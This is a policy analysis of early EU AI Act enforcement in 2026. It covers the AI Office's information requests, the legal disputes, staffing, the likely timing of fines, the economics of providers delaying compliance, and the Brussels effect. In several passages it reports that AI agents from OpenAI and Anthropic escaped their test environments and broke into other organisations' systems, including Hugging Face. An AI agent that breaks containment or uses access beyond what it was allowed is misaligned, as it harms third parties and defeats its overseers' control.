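
During tests in the months before August, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* on 31 July that the Commission was already talking to both companies, two days before it gained the power to demand answers.

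### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their safety duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

Commissioner Virkkunen described the requests in an interview that Euractiv published two days later (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen later said the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot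 break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September, the day Boursorama published *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). A spokesman told MLex that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen later confirmed that they included Chinese companies, but the Commission has not published a list.

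Reports differ on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, an October Reuters article carried by Dunya News, reports that all 30 or more companies received safety questions first and copyright questions later. Euractiv's account, in which fewer companies received safety questions, is more plausible because the safety duties apply only to providers of models with systemic risk, and few companies make such models. The Reuters article also gives the maximum fine as 7% of turnover, but for model providers it is 3%.

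The Commission's language became sharper in September. On 8 September, The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quoted its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirming that OpenAI had filed a report about a further incident. Three days later, Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

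*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents. But the reminder had no legal effect, and the Commission has not announced any order against a provider since.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October, Virkkunen said she was assessing the companies' replies. The same day, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

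Virkkunen announced in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules", but did not name any companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that day that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission had promised this sequence, with formal powers used once dialogue fell short.

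The Commission confirmed the two requests on 25 November. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, and asked whether the EU was affected and what they had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. The panel had contributed questions since its October meeting. These requests therefore look like a second round, narrower than the one in August.

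The Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

| Tool | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
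|---|---|
| Request for information | More than 30 companies in August; OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in October |
| Evaluation of a model under Article 92 | None |
| Structured dialogue or binding commitments | None |
| Order to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Formal proceedings | None, but possible in December or January |
| Fine | None |

The Commission does not have to publish every step, so it may have done more than the table shows. EU officials are also testing some models outside the AI Act's formal procedure. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model earlier in the year, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported. But voluntary access can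 be slow, judging by the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), whereas Article 92 would let the Commission set a deadline.

### Whether a provider can ignore a "simple request"

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Under EU competition law, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission can ask a company for information either by simple request or by formal decision. A company does not have to answer a simple request, and the Commission can fine it only for a wrong or misleading answer. If the Commission asks by decision, it can also fine the company for not answering.

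The AI Office may intend to work similarly. Euractiv reported that if a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send a new one, and that the company then risks a fine for failing to reply.

The AI Act's wording is stricter. Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, and says that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Neither article requires a second letter or a formal decision first. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen said before August that answering requests would become mandatory.

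The legal basis of the August letters is almost certainly Article 91. Virkkunen presented them as the first use of the new powers, and Article 91 is the power to request information from model providers. Each letter has to state its legal basis, so the recipients know it, but neither they nor the Commission appear to have published any of the letters.

The Commission can therefore probably fine a provider that ignores a simple request, but the provider would have two reasonable defences. First, Article 91 requires the letter to warn about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not about fines for silence. Second, a company that knows the term "simple request" from competition law could say it believed answering was voluntary, so it was not negligent.

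A second request that clearly states the duty to answer would remove both defences. A provider that ignores the first letter may gain a few weeks, but one that sends a misleading answer risks a fine immediately, even under the more lenient rules of competition law.

### Whether signatories got lighter treatment

The AI Office seems to have chosen the recipients of its August requests mainly by how well they had cooperated. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers did not receive the request because the Commission had been in "very close" dialogue with them. Regnier gave a similar explanation, according to Cornelißen, who cites an Agence Europe report that the letters went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

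This probably favoured signatories of the Code of Practice, since many had been talking to the AI Office for a year. But the Commission did not say it had spared companies because they signed.

Without the recipients' names, nobody outside the Commission can compare the two groups properly. The numbers show only that at least nine of the more than 30 recipients had not signed, since there were 22 signatories at the time.

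The October requests are clearer evidence that signing does not protect a company after a serious incident. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code, and they may face the first formal proceedings. Meta did not sign, and MLex lists models from all three companies among those involved in recent hacking incidents, but no similar request to Meta has been publicly reported. The Commission may have contacted Meta privately, or the incidents may differ in ways that matter to the Commission. But the public record does not show that a non-signatory was treated more harshly.

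Signing may therefore have reduced routine questions, mostly because signatories were already in contact with the AI Office. This is roughly what the Commission had promised.

### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that the Act did not apply to the incidents, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service".

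Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises the legal dispute that Euronews reported. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one put into service.

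An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why regulators would want to act, but it fits the wording of the exemption in Article 2(8) poorly. The exemption depends on when the testing takes place, not on what damage it causes. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that term for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape is hard to describe as one.

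The Commission has two better arguments. The first is that some of the models may already have been on the market. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as well as an unreleased model. If a company was already selling a model in the EU when it ran a test, that test was not pre-release testing.

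The Commission's broad definition of a model could extend this argument to unreleased versions. If an unreleased version shares its pre-training run with a product already on the EU market, the Commission could say that the model had been placed on the market before the test. That would disadvantage providers, although the same definition benefits them by letting them keep the grace period for updated models.

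The second argument is that the risk-assessment duty in Article 55 extends to a model's development. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the cases said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen also told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle.

The companies could reply that this would leave little of the exemption, because a large developer nearly always has one model on the market and another in testing. The Commission would have a stronger answer if it limited its case to models that were already on sale or that the company later released. It would then be judging whether the company had managed the risks of a product covered by the Act, rather than supervising every experiment.

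Timing is another obstacle. The attacks at the centre of both cases happened before 2 August 2026, and the Commission probably cannot fine a company for a breach that had ended by then. It would need to find a failure that continued or occurred after that date, such as a weak risk assessment the company was still using in the autumn or a misleading reply to the October request.

The October questions suit such a case because they cover what the companies have changed since the incidents. A late incident report could also lead to a fine if the delay continued after 2 August. According to Cornelißen, Regnier would not say when OpenAI submitted the report that the Commission confirmed in September.

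On balance, the Commission has good grounds for asking questions, since it needs the answers to find out which models were on the market and how the companies manage risk today. A fine for the escapes themselves would be much harder to defend.

### Staff and expertise

The AI Office has few people for this work. In July 2026, a Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The two counts may be based on different definitions of safety work, but they don't show a large increase in safety staff before enforcement began.

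The two teams together had 72 people, or just over two per company if 30 companies received requests. Not all of them can work on those companies, because the AI Office also supervises many AI systems and issues guidance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI estimated that only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

The Commission wants 38 more posts, but reports differ on whether they already exist. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press report, described the 38 people as a team that the EU had just introduced. Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed the posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Soares is probably right, because that report names the procedure that still had to approve them. The existing safety team also had 38 people, which may have caused the confusion.

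Pour Demain, a think tank, called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Even if all the new posts went to the AI Office's compliance and safety teams, those teams would grow only from 72 people to 110. The office's total of 145 is a less fair comparison because it includes people with other jobs.

Outside experts can fill part of the gap. The scientific panel has 60 members, and its questions for OpenAI and Anthropic show that the AI Office is using the panel. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and opened channels for whistleblowers, complainants and companies that build on other providers' models, according to Mätzler. Whistleblowers may be especially useful because the Commission cannot search a model provider's offices.

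Testing is harder to outsource. Christoph points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and some of them may have worked for the companies concerned. A small staff can send 30 letters in a day, but checking the answers and testing the models takes much longer. By 6 December, 15 weeks after the first letters, the AI Office had not announced any further step on copyright.

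Touzet wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models and to act before a major incident. The Office has only partly followed this advice. It questioned some of those providers within three weeks of gaining its powers, but it also wrote to dozens of companies about copyright, and its most advanced cases concern incidents that had already happened.

### Pressure from the United States and from within Europe

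Most of the leading model providers are American, so large fines could cause a dispute with the US government. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in an antitrust case about online advertising, President Donald Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. In December 2025, the US government imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act.

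Trump repeated his criticism in July 2026, when the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million for breaching the DMA. According to Soares, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". This was days before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers.

The threats have not stopped the Commission from fining American companies, as the Google decision shows. They may still affect which cases it opens, how long those cases take and how large the fines are. Outsiders would find such effects hard to detect, because the Commission can always say a delay is due to the complexity of the case.

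American pressure over the current investigations may be weaker than usual. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The US government would find it awkward to call European questions about those incidents an attack on American business while its own regulator was asking similar ones, though it could still object to a fine.

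The Commission also faces pressure in Europe to be tougher. Before August, civil-society organisations and researchers wrote to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the credibility of the rules depended on penalties in appropriate cases. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face attack with "silence". Touzet expected the first six months of enforcement, which end in early February 2027, to set the tone. The decision on proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic is likely to fall within that period.

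### How long the first fines took under other EU digital laws

Under three earlier digital laws, the first major fine came between eight and 27 months after the duties began.

| Law | Duties began | First major fine | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 25 May 2018 | Google, €50 million, 21 January 2019 | 8 months |
| DMA | 7 March 2024 | Apple, €500 million, and Meta, €200 million, 23 April 2025 | 13 months |
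| DSA, for the first very large platforms | 25 August 2023 | X, €120 million, 5 December 2025 | 27 months |
| AI Act, for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | None by 6 December 2026 | More than 16 months so far |

The figure for the AI Act is misleading on its own because the Commission could not impose fines for the first 12 of those 16 months, whereas regulators under the other laws could do so from the day the duties began. The Commission has had that power for only four months, since August 2026. If its first fine took as long as the first fines under the earlier laws, it would come at the end of March 2027 (GDPR), in September 2027 (DMA) or in November 2028 (DSA).

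The GDPR is the weakest comparison. National authorities enforce it, so many regulators could bring a first case, and some imposed small fines in 2018. The French authority issued the Google fine after privacy groups complained in the law's first days. Ireland's regulator, which leads many cases against large technology companies, took about two and a half years to issue its first fine against one, €450,000 against Twitter in December 2020.

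The DMA and DSA are closer comparisons because the Commission itself enforces them against large companies. It opened its first DMA cases 18 days after the duties began and its first DSA case, against X, after 115 days. By 6 December 2026, the AI Office had held its powers for 126 days without publicly opening a case, 11 days longer than the Commission took under the DSA. It could still open one within weeks.

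Most of the wait came after a case had opened. The first DMA fines came 13 months after opening, and the first DSA fine nearly 24 months after. If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic at the start of January 2027 and took as long, it would issue a fine between late January 2028 and December 2028.

A case under the AI Act may be slower. The Commission's DSA team was larger and had years of experience with competition law, as Christoph notes, while the AI Office is new to formal enforcement. The dispute over testing could also delay any examination of the facts. But the AI Office spent a year collecting information before its powers began, and it can fine a provider for withholding information without proving another breach.

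The type of breach may predict the timing of enforcement better than the law involved does. The DMA gives companies fairly specific instructions, and the first fines under it concerned Apple's limits on how app developers could direct customers to other offers, and Meta's requirement that users either pay or accept personalised advertising. The DSA imposes broad duties to manage risk, but the Commission's first fine under it penalised X for more concrete failures, namely its misleading blue checkmarks, poor advertising database and barriers to researchers. The part of the investigation about illegal content continued.

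If that pattern holds, the Commission is more likely to issue its first AI Act fine for a missing training summary or a misleading answer than for an inadequate risk assessment. It could prove either of the first two violations without deciding how safe a model has to be or whether the Act applies to a test. A less prominent company that never published its summary would be easier to fine than OpenAI or Anthropic, whose cases have attracted more attention.

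## Whether it pays a provider to wait

The Commission might not impose its first fine on a model provider until 2028. A provider could therefore put off the expensive parts of compliance and see whether the Commission acts.

### What counts as waiting

Waiting means doing less than Chapter V requires, or doing only what is cheap, until enforcement looks certain. A company is waiting if it released a new model in October 2025 and still has no training summary in December 2026, or if it publishes a vague one-page summary although it knows the Commission's template requires more.

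From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a provider is using the grace period for an older model or has refused to sign the Code of Practice and is complying in its own way, both of which are lawful. Meta, for example, has not signed the Code but has published training summaries for three of its Muse models, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list kept by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin.

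Some providers may simply have been confused. The Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) only nine days before the duty began. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of a "top 10 percent" list, one of the template's main requirements. Confusion was a fair excuse in autumn 2025 but is a poor one more than a year later.

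### The argument for waiting

The case for waiting has four premises:

1. A fine is unlikely, or years away.
2. It would be small compared with what the company saves by delaying.
3. The EU may soften the rules before the company has to comply.
4. Being late costs nothing apart from the fine.

The argument can work without the third premise, since a small and unlikely fine is a reason to wait even if the rules never change. But it fails if complying late would seriously harm the provider in ways other than a fine.

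Open Future suspected in December 2025 that the large developers were reasoning this way. It described them as "buying time" in a game of chicken, each waiting for another to publish the first full training summary.

### How likely a fine is

The economist Gary Becker formalised the standard theory of deterrence in 1968. As *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) summarises it, rational actors comply when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of breaking the rule. The expected penalty is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. In an example from *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a company with a 1% chance of a €1 million fine faces an expected penalty of €10,000.

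*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a larger case under India's data protection law. A company complies if

*k* < *ρ*(*F* + *L*)

where *k* is the yearly cost of complying, *F* the fine, *L* the loss of reputation and *ρ* the chance of suffering both. With a cost of 100 million rupees, a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion, complying is cheaper whenever the chance is above 2.9%. When fines are this large relative to costs, the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the maximum fine.

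Given the AI Office's small staff and its record so far, a provider could reasonably think a fine unlikely, but the chance varies by duty. Anyone can notice a missing training summary, and the AI Accountability Lab lists the models that seem to lack one, but risk assessments and technical documentation stay inside the company. According to the open letter calling for full enforcement, which Uuk reported, the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and the EU should build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

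A company that cared only about fines would therefore publish its summary and spend less on safety work. This would be risky, because the AI Office would probably discover poor safety work only after an incident, when the harm would also justify a larger fine.

Guessing the AI Office's priorities is risky too. On 31 July, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Office was expected to start with priorities such as safety and security. Just over three weeks later, the Office wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright, sooner than a company late only with its copyright duties might have expected from that report.

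#### Waiting until the regulator calls

A more careful provider might plan to comply as soon as the AI Office contacts it. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, offers some support for this plan. It recommends that regulators start with persuasion, move to warnings and penalties if a company resists, and keep the harshest measures for the few that still refuse. A company that cooperates at any stage can return to friendlier treatment. If the AI Office works this way, a provider loses little by waiting for the first letter.

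The Office's preference for dialogue resembles this model, but waiting only works for duties that a provider can meet quickly. A provider with good records could probably write a training summary in a few weeks, but it cannot do a pre-release risk assessment after the model has been released.

Waiting also works less well as other companies comply. In January 2026 almost no large developer had published a summary, so the AI Office could hardly have singled one out. A company that still has none in December stands out much more, and a small staff can deal with a few holdouts more easily than with a whole industry.

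### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a provider has annual worldwide turnover of €40 billion, including €6 billion from the EU. Its maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €1.2 billion. The probabilities below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation.

| | Weak enforcement | Strong enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fine | 5% | 30% |
| Size of the fine | €120 million (a tenth of the maximum) | €360 million (three tenths) |
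| Expected fine | €6 million | €108 million |
| Expected loss of sales | €15 million | €15 million |
| Total expected cost | €21 million | €123 million |

The loss of sales is based on a 1% chance that the Commission takes the provider's models off the EU market for three months, which would cost €1.5 billion in revenue. That figure overstates the damage because it counts revenue rather than profit and some customers would come back. Even so, under weak enforcement, the small risk of removal from the market costs the provider more than the risk of a fine.

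Whether a fine comes now or in a few years makes little difference. At an interest rate of 8%, a two-year wait reduces the present value of the expected fine under strong enforcement from €108 million to about €93 million. The expected fine is eighteen times as large in the strong-enforcement column as in the other, because a fine is six times as likely and three times as large.

### What compliance costs

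Estimates of compliance costs for general-purpose models are scarce. The most useful is from The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, whose *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the extra cost per model.

| Training compute | Internal evaluations | External evaluations | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
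| 10^26 operations | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The figure for internal evaluations of the smaller model assumes five additional staff working for three months at San Francisco salaries. The time increases by a third for each tenfold increase in compute.

These numbers are rough. The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with a draft from the European Parliament, which it considered the strictest version under negotiation, and used the low result to argue for tougher rules. The draft required a quality management system, which the final Act does not require of model providers. But the estimate leaves out the cost of a copyright policy and extra cybersecurity. It also treats most of the evaluation work as a one-off effort, whereas the Commission expects providers to manage risks for as long as the model exists.

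The Code of Practice gives no figure either. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the Code says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

Other published figures are for AI systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some types of system and up to 17% of a system's total cost. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's statistical office put the cost for a high-risk system at roughly $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year after that.

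The 17% figure cannot be scaled up to the largest models, because documentation costs do not rise in proportion to training costs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts training programmes for the 2026 frontier in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so applying 17% would give tens of millions for each model. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance-cost estimates in general "notoriously unreliable", and an error of five or ten times would not be surprising here.

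Delay also saves a provider less than the full cost of compliance. A provider that starts a year late still has to pay for the one-off work, so it gains only a year's interest on that money and avoids a year of running costs. It avoids the whole cost only if the rules change or it retires the model before anybody asks about it. A provider could realistically retire a model that soon, since large developers replace theirs within months, but the Commission can still impose a fine for several years after a breach ends.

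Providers would do much of the safety work even without the Act. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compares a draft of the Code's safety chapter with the existing commitments and practices of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds security requirements in nearly all the advanced-AI frameworks it examined, and incident reporting in many, including laws in California and New York. A developer with customers in those states would save little by skipping the same work in Europe.

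### Which assumption decides the result

Waiting pays if the chance of a fine is lower than the saving divided by the size of the fine. Leaving lost sales aside, the example company breaks even at these chances:

| What the company saves by waiting | If the fine is €120 million | If the fine is €360 million |
|---|---|---|
| €1.4 million (one large model) | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| €14 million (ten large models) | 12% | 4% |
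| €100 million | 83% | 28% |

For a single model at the published compliance cost, a chance of a fine just over 1% makes complying cheaper than waiting. For ten models, the result depends on how likely the company thinks a fine is. At the example's 5% chance of a €120 million fine, waiting saves €14 million and has an expected cost of €6 million. Including the possible loss of sales raises that expected cost to €21 million, which is more than waiting saves.

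A provider should compare its chance of a fine if it waits with its chance if it complies. Complying reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a provider that tries to comply can still make a mistake.

If waiting saved a provider €100 million, it would be worthwhile unless enforcement were very likely. Paperwork alone could hardly cost that much, but a summary of training data may be expensive because of what it reveals. If naming a data source raised a company's chance of losing a €5 billion copyright claim by two percentage points, the expected cost of disclosure would be €100 million.

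The published summaries give some support to this explanation. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab found that none of them mentioned the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. No provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains. Open Future also thinks developers may be reluctant to admit that they all train on nearly the same public material, but it doubts a full summary would expose real trade secrets.

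The case for waiting is therefore strongest for copyright disclosure and much weaker for routine documentation. If a company expects a summary of its training data to help the people suing it, a higher chance of a fine may not persuade it to publish the details. It may prefer to publish a vague summary, which also delays full disclosure but is harder to punish.

### Whether the rules might soften

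The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) why it can make sense to delay an investment that looks profitable today. If a company cannot get its money back and expects to learn something important soon, being able to decide later has value. The company should invest now only if the benefit exceeds the cost plus the value of being able to wait.

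Compliance partly fits this theory. A company can't recover what it spent on complying if the EU drops a duty, and companies that prepared early for the high-risk rules had reason to regret it when the Digital Omnibus postponed them. But the theory assumes that the company is allowed to wait. A model provider that delays complying with duties that already apply is infringing them and risks a fine.

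In the example, suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the EU will abolish the duties within a year. Not spending the €14 million now would save it an expected €1.4 million, plus about €1 million in interest. That is less than the expected fine of €6 million, even under weak enforcement. Ignoring interest, waiting would break even if the chance of abolition were 43%.

Even if the EU does not abolish anything, the AI Office could accept less detail, for instance by revising its template. But a revision could also make the template stricter. Open Future, which campaigns for stronger rules, called training-data transparency one of the few areas with broad political agreement that the existing rules are too weak.

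Providers also learn less by waiting than they did. In autumn 2025, a company could learn a good deal by seeing how others filled in a new form. By December 2026, it already had dozens of completed summaries to compare.

### What else lateness costs

Some companies have already received formal questions partly because they were late. Missing summaries were one reason the AI Office sent its copyright requests in August, and replying to a request takes lawyers' time.

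A provider that documents a model two years after training it will probably spend more and produce worse documentation, because engineers leave and datasets change. Customers that cannot get the information they need may also complain to the AI Office.

The effect of reputation is harder to estimate. Criticism from a digital-rights organisation such as Open Future is unlikely to make many business customers change supplier. A formal finding that a provider had neglected safety would probably worry them more.

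Companies may also care about rules for reasons unrelated to penalties. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* describes the work of psychologist Tom Tyler, who argues that people obey the law mainly because they consider the authority behind it legitimate. It also cites a study of daycare centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000). When the centres began fining parents for arriving late, more parents came late because they treated the fine as the price of extra time.

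If the Commission's first fine is small, other providers may treat it as a fee for keeping their training data private. The comparison with parents is limited, since companies have lawyers and boards and may react differently. A fine under the AI Act also doesn't let a provider continue as before, because the Commission can still order it to comply.

### What providers did before August 2026

There seem to be no public figures for how many providers notified a model with systemic risk, appointed a representative or joined a compliance dialogue in the first year. The European Commission has described that year only in general terms. Mätzler calls the supervision very cooperative, and reads the August requests as based on the assumption that companies had used the time to draft their documents and appoint a representative.

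The training summary is the only duty whose results everyone can see. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). In March, the same researchers pointed out in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that none came from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They presumed these companies were exploiting the months before the Commission could enforce the duty.

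Four of the five summaries passed the researchers' quality test, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project. The one for Microsoft's Phi model failed. The researchers concluded that well-funded companies could do what small teams had already done. Those companies can write the summaries, but open projects often train on datasets they have already published, so they have less to lose by describing them.

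| Date | Summaries found | Models apparently missing one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

At least 34 of the summaries on the August list appeared after mid-January, as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers approached. This fits deterrence theory well. Large developers did little while the Commission could not fine them and had promised signatories some leniency, then published around the time fines became a real risk. Some may have needed the extra months to prepare, but a company the size of Google is unlikely to have needed a year to fill in a six-page form.

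### What changed after August 2026

The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but the share of models with a summary did not rise. The AI Accountability Lab found summaries for 66% of the entries on its two lists in August and 63% in December. Developers released new models between the two counts, and the Lab had announced that it would count closely related models separately.

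Neither number is an exact count of breaches. Some of the 46 models may come from training runs that qualify for the grace period, and a single Google document can cover a family of models. But the December lists include nothing from Alibaba or Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers, so the true number of missing summaries could be higher.

Microsoft accounts for 20 of the 80 summaries and completed several of them well before they were due. These cover models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which date from 2023 and do not need a summary until August 2027.

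Chinese developers changed most visibly. In early August the Lab could find a summary from only one, MiniMax. By December ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek had published summaries too. The AI Office's requests are a plausible reason, since some went to Chinese companies, though the recipients' names are not public.

#### Large American developers

| Provider | Summaries found by early December | Models apparently missing one | Usual grades for transparency and usefulness |
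|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 | C and D+ |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | C+ and D+ |
| Google | 2 | 14 | C+ and C |
| Meta | 3 | None listed | C and D+ |

These companies no longer ignore the duty, but they put little effort into it. In August the Lab accused most providers of trying to "box-tick" their way out of the rules. It found that most of them named Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. The grades are the Lab's own, and a D+ does not prove a breach. But companies that want to avoid an obvious violation while revealing as little as possible would likely publish vague summaries like these.

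The Anthropic models without summaries are all older releases, from Claude Opus 4.1 to the 4.6 models. Every later Claude model on the Lab's lists has one. If the older models did not qualify for the grace period, Anthropic has complied only for its newer releases, and it may avoid writing the missing summaries if it retires the older models before the AI Office asks for them.

#### Open-weight developers

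Openness about data predicts compliance better than openness about weights, which does not make a developer more punctual. The best grades go to projects that publish their weights and are also open about their data, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. IBM publishes the weights of its Granite models and has signed the whole Code, yet the Lab lists four Granite models, none with a summary. DeepSeek's summary for its open V4 model received a D+ on both measures. This pattern again suggests that disclosure is the main burden of complying.

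#### Smaller firms

Smaller companies vary widely. Bria AI, which makes image models, earned high grades for two summaries but has none for its newer FIBO 1.5. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, has published a summary for FLUX.3 but not for four versions of FLUX.2. The Lab found no summary from Almawave in Italy or from WRITER, an American company that sells AI to businesses.

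For a small provider without a systemic-risk model, waiting saves very little. If its turnover is €10 million, its maximum fine is €15 million, and a 5% chance of being fined a tenth of that has an expected cost of €75,000. The Future Society cites an estimate of €20,000 to €30,000 for the technical documentation of a high-risk system, and a small model may need less. A copyright policy and a training summary would add to the cost of complying, but probably not enough to make waiting clearly worthwhile.

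When such a company has published nothing, it may not know that it counts as a provider. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* makes a similar distinction in data protection, where the best way to make a firm comply depends on its intentions and how well it understands the law. A letter explaining the duty may be enough for a small firm that has overlooked it. A large developer with a legal department already knows the rule, so the AI Office would have to convince it that a vague summary could lead to a fine.

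## When compliance in Europe becomes compliance worldwide

A provider that decides to comply can apply the EU's rules to its models in every market, follow them only in Europe, or keep a model out of the EU. The choice affects people outside Europe, because a company that tests a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy European law has also tested it for users in Brazil and Japan. It also affects the Commission, which has less leverage over a provider that can do without European customers.

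### The conditions for a Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. She argues that companies adopt these rules worldwide out of self-interest when five conditions hold:

- Market size: the EU market is too valuable to give up.
- Regulatory capacity: the EU has the expertise and the sanctions to enforce its rules.
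- Strict rules: the EU demands more than other governments do.
- Immovable targets: the rules apply to something that cannot easily go elsewhere, such as consumers. Capital, by contrast, can move.
- Non-divisibility: making a separate version for each market is impractical or too expensive.

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects that this theory began as a description and became a claim that European values deserve to prevail. The description can be right even if that claim is wrong, since a company may follow EU rules everywhere simply because doing so is cheaper.

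Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the Commission's draft of the AI Act. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU market and then whether to sell one version of its product or two. They call it a de facto Brussels effect when a company stays and sells the EU-compliant version elsewhere without having to, and a de jure effect when other governments copy the EU's rules.

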